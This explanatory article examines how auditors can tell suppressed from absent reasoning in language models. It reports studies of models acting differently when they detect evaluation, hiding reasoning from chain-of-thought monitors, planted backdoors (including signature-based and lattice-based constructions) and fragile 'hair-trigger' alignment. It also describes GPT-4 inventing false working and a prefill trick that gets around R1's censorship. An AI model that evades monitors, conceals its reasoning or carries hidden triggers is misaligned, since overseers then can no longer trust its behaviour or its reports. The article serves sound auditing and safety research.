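# Telling suppressed from absent reasoning in AI systems: the limits of output audits and what inspecting generation requires

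## What output audits see, and what suppressed and absent reasoning are

An output audit examines an AI system using only its final outputs on inputs the auditor chooses. Most measurement of language models works this way, with someone sending in questions and scoring the answers. The method is cheap, and outsiders can apply it to systems whose makers share nothing else, but it gives much less information about how the system produced an answer. When an answer shows no sign of some piece of reasoning, the auditor often cannot tell whether that reasoning was *suppressed*, meaning the model did it but left it out of the answer, or *absent*, meaning the model never did it.

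People rely on outputs to answer questions that depend on whether reasoning is suppressed or absent, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or whether training has removed a bad habit. Other evidence about a model's reasoning is also getting harder to obtain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

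### From prompt to returned answer

Suppose a user types "Is 391 prime?" into a chat window. The system combines the question with any instructions from the service's operator, which the user usually doesn't see. The combined text is the *prompt*. Software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists using the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, has 94 layers. The lists each layer produces are called *activations*, and one trip through the stack is a *forward pass*. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes billions of computations and thousands of internal vectors being reduced to one token in this process.

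After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If "No" scores 2, "Yes" scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, "No" gets a probability of about 73% and "Yes" about 27%. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The software then picks a token, either the one with the highest score or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. A reader who sees only "No" can't tell whether "Yes" was a close second.

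The model then runs again, with the chosen token added to the text, to produce the next token. Recent models use this loop to write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. For 391 it might contain a few trial divisions. After the model writes the answer, a filter outside the model can block or replace it. Providers also commonly hide the chain of thought or return only a summary of it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a sample response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens are reasoning tokens that the caller cannot read.

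| Stage | For "Is 391 prime?" | Does an output audit see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, plus the operator's instructions | Only the auditor's own part |
| Activations | Whatever the layers compute about 391 | No |
| Logits | "No" 2, "Yes" 1, and so on | No |
| Chosen tokens | One for each forward pass | Only those in the returned answer |
| Chain of thought | Perhaps trial division by 2, 3, 5 and so on | No |
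| Answer as the model wrote it | Perhaps "No, it is 17 × 23" | Only if no filter changes it |
| Returned answer | "No" | Yes |

An output audit needs only *black-box access*, which lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* lets an auditor inspect or alter a model's weights, activations or gradients (a gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the result). Some auditors have access between the two, for instance to the chain of thought but not the weights. Anyone who runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can read their raw chain of thought, but the company's hosted models do not offer it, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

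### What counts as reasoning

For an auditor, reasoning is intermediate computation on which the answer depends. The remainder when 391 is divided by 7 is intermediate because it comes between the question and the verdict. The verdict depends on it if a different remainder could have changed the verdict. Steps that could not have changed the verdict are decoration and don't count as reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing written reasoning for this dependence by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

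Their own definition is narrower. They treat reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has turned up so far. Trial division, for example, stops at 17 for 391 but has to go on to 19 for 397, which is prime. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so they argue that it cannot in general carry out a search of open-ended length, and that written steps get around this limit. But 391 takes no more than eight small divisions, and a large model might do these, or use some shortcut, within its activations without writing anything down. The wider definition is therefore safer for an audit.

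Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, but they argue for written traces because outsiders can inspect them. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech reduced other people's access to his reasoning but not the reasoning itself. They also distinguish reasoning from memorization. A model that has seen "391 = 17 × 23" in a table of factors and simply retrieves it gives a correct, well-founded answer even though reasoning is absent.

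### One answer with three possible histories

391 looks prime and isn't. Its square root is just under 20, so it is enough to try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The first six leave remainders, and 17 goes in exactly 23 times. (A quicker route is to notice that 391 is 400 − 9, which is 20 − 3 times 20 + 3.)

Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime and answers only "No". It may have found that 391 is 17 × 23, either in written reasoning or in its activations. If so, the answer omits suppressed reasoning, which is computation that ran and was relevant to the task, but whose content or conclusion is missing from the output under audit. In this example, only the conclusion appears in the output. The term doesn't imply an intent to hide anything, since reasoning can also be suppressed because the user asked for a one-word answer.

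Alternatively, the model guessed, although it would have factored the number with a different prompt. The reasoning is then absent, because it did not take place when the model produced the output. The model has an *unexpressed ability*, meaning that it could do this reasoning but did not on this occasion.

Or the model guessed because it cannot factor 391 at all. The reasoning is absent here too, and no ability stands behind it.

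The output is "No" in every case. Even a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that answers "No" for all 450 three-digit odd numbers would be right 68% of the time, as only 143 of them are prime. An auditor can ask more questions, but for formal reasons these cannot always settle the matter.

In 2023, researchers gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of 500 numbers, all of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They interpret this as evidence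 that neither version was checking. In one transcript, the March version lists the candidate divisors of 19,997 up to 139 and then says that none of them divides it, without showing any division. They call this pretending. Given the results on composites they are probably right, though a list without divisions doesn't by itself show that no division took place.

*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, by the original researchers, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, also reports 84% accuracy for the March version and 51% for June at telling primes from composites. The paper attributes part of the drop to the June version being less likely to write a chain of thought when asked. If so, March had some real ability that June may have kept but not used. This conflicts less with Narayanan and Kapoor's result than it seems to, because they excluded every composite with a factor below 30, and those are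 the easiest to identify. Both results depended heavily on which numbers were tested. Nobody could have worked out the explanation from the answers to the first 500 questions.

Unexpressed ability is hard to demonstrate even with follow-up questions. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before writing any working, and then supported its wrong answers with false claims. For example, it said that 10,733 was composite and gave its factors as 3 × 3,577. When the researchers asked in a fresh session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered "No". GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in this way across three sets of questions, so it seems to have had knowledge that it failed to use.

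The evidence from the prime numbers is weaker than the figure suggests. Every number in that set was prime, so "No" was the right reply to practically any question about a proposed factor, and a model that habitually answered "No" would have scored just as well. A different set, about US senators, gives better evidence. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a senator who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale separately, it correctly replied that he went to Bowdoin, an answer that a habit of saying "No" could not produce.

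### Where reasoning drops out

The system around a model can keep its reasoning out of the returned answer. A filter may delete a passage that the model wrote openly, or a summariser may drop a step that mattered. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, states that callers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that many Claude models return no summary unless the caller asks for one. A length limit can also cut off the output. OpenAI warns developers that reasoning tokens can use up the whole allowance before any visible text appears, in which case the caller pays for the reasoning and receives nothing.

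A model may write something in its chain of thought and leave it out of its answer. Often this is just for brevity, but the omissions can also follow a pattern. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts, chains of thought and final answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek, and finds that on sensitive topics the answers omit factual content that the reasoning text can help to recover.

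The chain of thought may leave out a consideration that moved the answer, or justify a conclusion the model had already reached. Nwadike and colleagues review experiments in which answers hardly changed when researchers cut the stated reasoning short or inserted errors into it, which suggests that the text and the computation were only loosely connected. They also report the counterargument that a cue can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the text never names it, so an unmentioned cue doesn't mean the whole text misrepresents the model's reasoning. In AISI's tests, as described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and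 Bearman, 2026) lists drift away from ordinary language, which can make the reasoning unreadable, as a separate way for monitoring to fail.

Some computation never becomes words. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 multiplication problems and told it to reply "N/A" whenever the product met a condition, such as being odd. The model had to answer at once, so it had to settle the condition without written working, and the text would not show whether it had done so. On problems with an odd product, it followed the rule 33.5% of the time. This rose to 44.5% when the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, which carry no information about the problem but give the model more positions at which to compute. The condition is easy to check (a product is odd exactly when both factors are), and on harder conditions the extra tokens made no significant difference for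 this model. Newer models can solve much harder problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes.

An answer can also form inside the model and fail to reach the output. Oliver's Notes describes several ways this can happen, all of which look like ignorance from the outside. A later component may lower the score of a token that earlier layers favoured, or the layers may never move the information to where it affects the output. Probability may spread over several phrasings so that none of them looks likely. Refusal training may change the output while leaving the internal trace of the answer intact.

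Training shapes what happens at the locations on this route that are inside the model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) collects causes of reduced monitorability that other researchers have proposed. Developers may use a monitor's judgments of the chain of thought in training, so the model learns to write text that the monitor accepts. The chain of thought may accidentally be included in what graders score. The same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits rewarded in the answer can spread to the reasoning. The paper adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted.

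OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates the causes in a similar way. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and training on model-generated text can increase a model's ability to control its chain of thought. OpenAI treats measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

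None of this requires intent. Length limits, terse answer formats and badly designed rewards are enough to cause it. A model may also withhold something deliberately, which is the case safety testers worry about most, but its output can be identical to that of a model with a strict summariser. Davies and Bearman recommend looking for the earliest point at which something went wrong. That advice applies here because the summary isn't at fault for leaving out a computation that never became text.

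### Why the difference matters

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software, and gets poor answers. If the model can't find them, the result is reassuring and should hold until someone trains the model further or gives it better tools. If it can but didn't, the result holds only for the conditions of the test. Another prompt, a larger allowance of reasoning tokens or a small amount of retraining may bring the ability out. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a model's behaviour can so easily differ from its abilities. Models get most of their abilities from pretraining, which is expensive. Companies then adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that they repeat often and that can bring out or suppress abilities.

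The same goes for whatever in a model's reasoning steers it towards bad behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a check on a *model organism*, a model that researchers trained to have a known fault. This one was trained to choose a particular wrong answer, the "hack" answer, when a multiple-choice question contained a cue. On 30 such questions, a second model read the reasoning without the final letter and judged which option it led to. Among the responses that ended on the correct letter, 33% had reasoning that still led to the hack answer.

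An output audit would have marked all of those responses as good behaviour. Some would probably go wrong under slightly different conditions, though the check did not test that. After training to suppress the fault, the figure was at most 7% for every method the researchers tried, so the training had changed more than the last letter. The sample is small, and the judge made at least one mistake, which the researchers caught by hand.

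The remedies also differ. If a summariser dropped the factors of 391, the provider can change the summariser. If the model guessed when it could have calculated, asking it to work step by step may be enough. If it cannot factor the number, it needs a calculator or more training, and questioning it further won't help. Questioning can even make things worse, because a model pressed to show its working may invent it, as GPT-4 did with its factors for 10,733.

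## Why identical outputs cannot settle the question

If one model factors 391, another guesses, and both give the same answers to every question an auditor asks, their transcripts are identical. The transcripts therefore give the auditor no evidence about which model factored the number.

Different internal processes can produce the same outputs, and an output audit collects only a finite number of outputs. If suppressed reasoning and absent reasoning would have made those outputs equally likely, the outputs are not evidence for one over the other and should not change the auditor's opinion. For some pairs of models, this condition holds on every possible input, so an output audit cannot distinguish them. For many others, the auditor can distinguish them by choosing better questions.

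### What a tie does to a probability

Suppose an auditor initially gives suppression a 20% probability and absence 80%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under suppression than under absence. If the outputs are equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability of suppression stays at 20%, however many answers the auditor collects.

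Suppose the auditor has a test that is positive in 80% of cases where reasoning is suppressed and 20% of cases where it is absent. If 200 of 1,000 models have suppressed reasoning and the other 800 have none, the test is positive for 160 models in each group. A positive result therefore raises the probability of suppression from 20% to 50%, which is a large increase but still leaves absence equally likely. A negative result lowers the probability to about 6% (40 of 680 models).

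A second alarm, from another test with the same error rates, would raise the probability to 80%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Running the same test twice on the same model usually doesn't give independent errors. In practice, researchers estimate the error rates by trying the test on model organisms, where they already know what is hidden.

### Putnam's super-spartans and Block's machine

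Philosophers studied both halves of this problem decades before anyone audited a language model. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) argues against logical behaviourism, the view that all talk of mental states translates into talk of actual and possible behaviour. Putnam imagines "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They still admit to pain, in a pleasant voice. In his "X-world", people have suppressed even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word, though any of them may be thinking that the pain is intolerable. An observer could not use overt behaviour alone to distinguish them from people who really don't know what pain is.

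Putnam argued that pain causes behaviour, and that a cause can be present without its usual effects. He compared pain to polio. After scientists discovered the polio virus, doctors could say that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease.

The X-worlders correspond to suppressed reasoning. The precedent for absent reasoning is a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. A large team of programmers lists every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It continues this way until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers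 did all the thinking before the conversation began.

Nobody could build the full list, but it is easy to make a table big enough for a model to pass an ordinary audit. A model that had memorised 450 entries could classify every three-digit odd number correctly without doing any division.

Block also distinguished a disposition, what a system will do given some input, from a capacity, what it would do given that input and the right internal state. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer sensibly but has lost the disposition. An unexpressed ability is a capacity in this sense, but output audits mostly measure dispositions.

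Block's conclusion about intelligence has critics. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. This dispute matters less for an audit, because whether a model divided 391 by 17 depends on which process ran, whatever the right account of intelligence is.

### A theorem about finite tests

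Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turns the argument into a theorem. It concerns *alignment*, roughly whether a model's objectives are the intended ones, and it treats alignment as a hidden fact that an evaluator tries to infer from behaviour. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of exchanges, which is smaller than the set of all possible exchanges.
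- The model can make its behaviour depend on a cue that correlates with being under evaluation. The cue might be a standard preamble or a typical question format, and it need not identify the test with certainty.
- At least two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour on all the tested exchanges and different behaviour somewhere else.

Under these assumptions, no test restricted to those exchanges can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's replies, averaged over the cues the model might receive. The probabilities of the questions don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and by the third assumption those of the replies are the same under both. Every possible transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

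The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and the proof would work just as well for a model that couldn't recognise a test. A model's ability to recognise tests gives us a reason to expect the difference in behaviour to lie where the evaluator isn't looking, which is also why more testing of the same kind may not help. The proof isn't specific to alignment, so the two hypotheses could equally be "it worked out the factors" and "it guessed", provided they would lead to different behaviour on some untested question.

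Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can diverge between tests and use. Let *I* be the information that the model's observations give it about which situation it is in. The probability of any particular action can then differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). If the model has no such information, its behaviour cannot differ. But even when *I* is 0.01, about a seventieth of the information needed for certainty, the probability can differ by up to 14 percentage points.

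In one simulation, agents have to cross a grid with lava tiles. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time. Another 100,000 runs with guardrails would not have revealed the difference, but a handful without them would have, since the conditional agent must have failed on nearly all of those.

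To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a refusal label when the operator's instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment, and it chose the right label every time on new prompts. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, only 15.9% of responses had the right label and two-thirds had no valid label. An auditor who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

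Santos-Grueiro regards the ease of this fine-tuning as evidence against some people's expectation that training favours simple models over ones with a hidden switch. The evidence is weak, because the training examples explicitly required the switch. It shows that a developer can install one easily, but not how often one arises when nobody wants it.

### When unlimited testing fails too

The theorem assumes a finite test, but some properties can't be determined even by testing every possible input. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that two models can agree on every input and still react differently to further training. They construct such a pair by changing two consecutive layers of a network so that the changes cancel out.

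Two networks can give the same output for every input and still learn differently from the same example. A simple network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 it multiplies by 6, and with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 it does the same, so no input can separate the two versions. Suppose each is then trained for one step on a single example, with input 1 and target 7. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a squared-error loss (halved, as is usual) and a step size of 0.1, the first network now multiplies by 7.36 and the second by 9.76.

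A large network has enough freedom for its trainers to choose what behaviour a further training step will bring out. Bakman and colleagues trained language models to behave well with their current weights and badly after one step of training on harmless data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty, then failed badly after that one step. The researchers built this fragility on purpose, so the result shows only that such models can exist. But that is enough to rule out any general guarantee based on questions and answers alone, however many are used.

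Cryptography gives a still stronger result. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company might plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the application. Measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary applications won't reveal the backdoor.

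One version works for any model and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and it is infeasible to produce even one valid signature without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker that treats part of each application as a message and another part, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the model handles them normally. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and approves the loan.

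Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result holds even for someone who has the altered model's weights, though that person might notice the checker itself, which the construction isn't designed to hide. This version therefore defeats black-box testing but not necessarily white-box inspection.

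Another version does defeat white-box inspection, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker replaces those weights with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the decision. Even an inspector with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves cannot detect the backdoor without solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, based on a different hard problem.

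The white-box result was presented as a proof of concept. Large models aren't built this way, because training normally goes on to adjust all the layers, and whether such a backdoor would survive that is an open question. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, for training procedures that include a step to obfuscate the network. All of these results assume an attacker who designs the concealment. They matter a great deal to anyone auditing a model from a supplier they don't trust, but they give little reason to think that ordinary training hides reasoning in the same way.

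### What outputs can still show

Outputs can still be useful evidence. They fail to distinguish suppressed from absent reasoning only when both accounts predict them equally well, and an auditor can often find outputs for which the predictions differ. The obvious way is to vary the questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they added composite numbers to the test of GPT-4. Asking a model directly also sometimes reveals what it left out.

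Asking the same question repeatedly can also help. Suppose that models which factor 391 answer "No" 95% of the time, and models which guess answer "No" 73% of the time. A single "No" barely distinguishes them. But the first kind of model has about a 60% chance of answering "No" ten times in a row, and the second about a 4% chance, so ten in a row would raise a 20% prior for hidden factoring to about 78%. The weakness of this method is that an auditor would have to learn the assumed percentages from other models.

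Where a provider supplies logits, they give the same information directly, and they can differ even when the text is identical. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, an older model. Half always chose harmless actions in role-play scenarios, and half misbehaved when the scenario implied that they wouldn't be caught. The researchers formed 324 pairs, one model of each kind, and tried to identify the misbehaving model using only prompts on which both gave the same answer. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to those answers identified it in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose prompts on which confidence would reveal little, so logits might do better elsewhere. Adding random noise to the activations and checking which model shifted towards misbehaviour identified it in 98% of pairs.

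Outputs are better evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. If a model factors a large number it has never seen before, it can factor, even if it later fails. A run of failures, or of clean safety tests, proves much less. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) quantifies this limit for a model that behaves differently only on rare "trigger" inputs. If a fraction ε of test questions are triggers, hitting at least one with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε random questions. A 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 questions therefore requires about 30,000 questions. Conversely, 500 clean answers are consistent with a trigger rate of up to 0.6% at the same level of confidence.

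A service with a million requests a day would hit the 1-in-10,000 trigger about 100 times daily. A trigger can also be much more common in use than in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. A tester can anticipate snow and choose questions that cover it. Careful choice doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because every question then has the same small chance of hitting one. A password-locked model shows some ability only after a secret string, so the chance of hitting its trigger at random is practically zero.

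### Whether the gap returns inside the model

If outputs can't settle the matter, the next step is to look at the activations. Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows two models that behave identically in a test to be distinguished if their internal states differ systematically, although Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can always find the difference.

An auditor who sees only outputs may lack the facts needed to decide the question. With the weights and the input, the auditor can rerun every step of the computation, so all the facts are available, but they still have to be interpreted. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors show that interpretation can be infeasible in the worst case. More ordinary errors are probably a bigger problem in practice.

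Clymer and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that represented "it is safe to misbehave". Adding it to the activations exposed the misbehaving model in every pair, but subtracting it worked equally well, and random noise worked about as well. The test could tell the models apart, but the direction probably didn't represent what the researchers had hoped.

In Srivastava's analysis, white-box testing also depends on how well an auditor can read the internals. He assumes a probe that detects the trigger state with a quality between 0 and 1. With a perfect probe and access to real usage, about 39,500 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the quality quadruples that number, which grows without limit as the quality approaches zero.

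Putnam anticipated this difficulty. Even if a particular electrical spike in the brain always accompanies pain in ordinary people, and X-worlders show the spike too, a sceptic can reply that nobody has checked the correlation in X-worlders, who may differ from ordinary people. Probes face the same objection, because researchers calibrate them on cases with known answers and then apply them to cases where the answers are unknown.

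Putnam thought richer evidence could overcome this. He imagined brain waves that a simple scheme decodes into coherent English, matching what ordinary people report thinking. If the X-worlders' waves also decoded into English about unbearable pain, chance would be a hopeless explanation. He allowed that later evidence might still overturn the conclusion, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about how well the first kind had fooled everyone. But he denied that scientists must rule out every conceivable alternative before believing anything. Astronomers accept that there is cadmium in the sun because of lines in its spectrum, without first heating cadmium there to check that it produces those lines.

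Such a reading is credible when it fits a lot of other evidence, some of which has to be behavioural. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues this for evidence meant to persuade decision-makers that an AI is misaligned. On this view, evidence from internals could be enough if the malign reasoning that researchers find there also predicts what the AI does. Similarly, in the arithmetic case, a probe's detection of 17 in the activations for 391 is more credible if the probe also predicts which other numbers the model will factor correctly.

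## Recovering the record of how an output was produced

Before looking for missing reasoning inside a model, an auditor should check whether the product around the model removed it. A filter or summariser works on ordinary text, which is much easier to interpret than activations. If a server log shows that the model wrote "391 = 17 × 23" and a later step cut this to "No", the auditor has found the suppressed reasoning and needs no further test for that output. The provider usually holds such logs, so an outsider needs its cooperation or a legal right to see them.

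### What a usable record contains

A *generation record* holds what someone would need to trace an output or generate it again.

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, including numerical precision | Services can run different versions under one name |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | It may tell the model to avoid a subject or to reason briefly |
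| Full input, including retrieved documents | Text the user never typed can trigger a refusal |
| Raw chain of thought | It may contain what the answer leaves out |
| Tool calls and their results | The model may have done the work in a tool |
| Sampling settings and random seed | They determine which token the software picks from the logits |
| Logits, if the provider kept them | They show whether another answer was a close second |
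| Every filter or rewrite, with the text before and after | This is direct evidence of suppression outside the model |

The model's name alone isn't enough to establish how an output was produced, because faults in how a model is run can look like faults in the model itself. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some services' use of tools was only 61–72% similar to the reference version's. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

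The system prompt and the tool log are easy to overlook. *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post, points out that in OpenAI's gpt-oss models a line in the system prompt sets how hard the model reasons, so a model that reasons little may be following an instruction. The post also mentions older models that, with reasoning switched off, wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool and sent them to a destination that discards text, which only the tool log would show.

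### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

People use "reasoning" for several kinds of text. One is the raw chain of thought, which could influence the answer because the model generates each token based on the earlier ones. In gpt-oss, the raw chain of thought is ordinary text that follows a special marker, and software diverts it into a separate stream.

A provider's summary of a model's reasoning is a separate text that had no influence on the answer. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, written when OpenAI's o3 was current, criticized the lack of a tool for checking such summaries against the original reasoning. Anyone who has both texts can compare them, so an auditor should ask for both.

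The same article gives OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, but that is no reason to withhold it from an auditor who keeps it confidential. OpenAI also feared that publishing the text would create pressure to clean it up in training, which could teach models to stop writing down bad thoughts. That worry applies to audits too, since a company embarrassed by a finding might train its model to stop producing the offending text.

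A model asked to explain its answer generates the explanation with that answer already in its context, and may be justifying a guess. GPT-4, for example, gave false factors for 10,733 after it had committed to an answer.

A caller may receive little record of a model's reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. With a plain prompt, the model used an average of 1,709 reasoning tokens per case, more than the 1,341 in its visible output. OpenAI billed for the reasoning but never returned it, and the summary of it was empty in half the cases. When the model worked from the court's official guide, reasoning rose to 3,550 tokens and empty summaries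 fell to 7%.

An auditor who took an empty summary as a sign of absent reasoning would have been badly wrong. The token count shows that the model wrote something, but not what it wrote or whether the verdict depended on it. Raina and colleagues warn that the visible assessment may not give the reasons behind the verdict. They found almost no correlation (0.08) between how thorough an assessment was and whether the verdict matched the court's. This is only weak evidence that the model reached its verdict independently of the assessment. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, and the model was hardly more accurate than always predicting one, so there was little accuracy for thoroughness to explain.

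### Comparing a hosted service with a local copy

If the provider won't supply the text before and after filtering but the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy without the provider's filters and send it the same requests. If content appears in the copy's output but not in the hosted service's, this suggests that something in the service is suppressing it. If the content appears in neither, its absence is probably due to the weights, although the service may also have a filter.

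DeepSeek's R1 has both kinds of restriction. Fortune (2025) reported that the hosted version, when asked about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, wrote paragraphs on human rights violations and then replaced them with a stock message. A model cannot take back tokens it has already sent, so software outside it must have replaced the text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares R1's reasoning with its answers, and also found an outright block on 12 of 646 sensitive prompts sent to the official API (the interface for developers). Four produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. The error clearly comes from the service, but the source of the blank replies is more ambiguous.

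However, people who run R1 privately still encounter censorship. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 typically left the space for its reasoning empty. It then gave a template-like answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. The model had not written any reasoning text for a filter to delete.

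That doesn't mean R1 was unable to reason about these subjects. When the researchers started its reasoning with a few stock words, R1 continued reasoning and answered 97.86% of the prompts. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) used a similar method to get an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that a filter in the service affects only that provider's users, whereas a restriction in the weights is copied along with the model.

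The comparison can mislead when the copies are different versions of a model. In early 2025 the blog Interconnected put two political questions to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on a laptop, on their makers' own services and on a third-party cloud. Both models answered on the laptop, DeepSeek's own service declined both questions, and the blog concluded that the censorship happens in the cloud. But the laptop copy of DeepSeek was V2, which was no longer the company's latest model. DeepSeek also refused the question about 1989 on the third-party cloud, where its maker's own filters are unlikely to have been running, so the weights are a more likely cause of that refusal.

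Small "distilled" versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by training other models on R1's outputs, can lead to the same mistake. Naseh and colleagues found that these censored at most 0.30% of the prompts that R1 censored. Someone who runs one on a laptop and calls it R1 will blame a filter for censorship that comes from R1's weights. R1's censorship also varied by language, from 99.57% of the prompts in Chinese to 61.16% in Farsi. A fair comparison therefore needs the same weights, prompts, language and settings, with several runs of each prompt.

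An auditor without a local copy of a model can sometimes compare two routes to it. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked models routine questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them through its maker's own API. It answered all 20 when a third-party proxy sent identical requests to the same vendor's backend, so the route was responsible for the refusals. Eight of the refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer concludes that a refusal rate describes a model and a route together.

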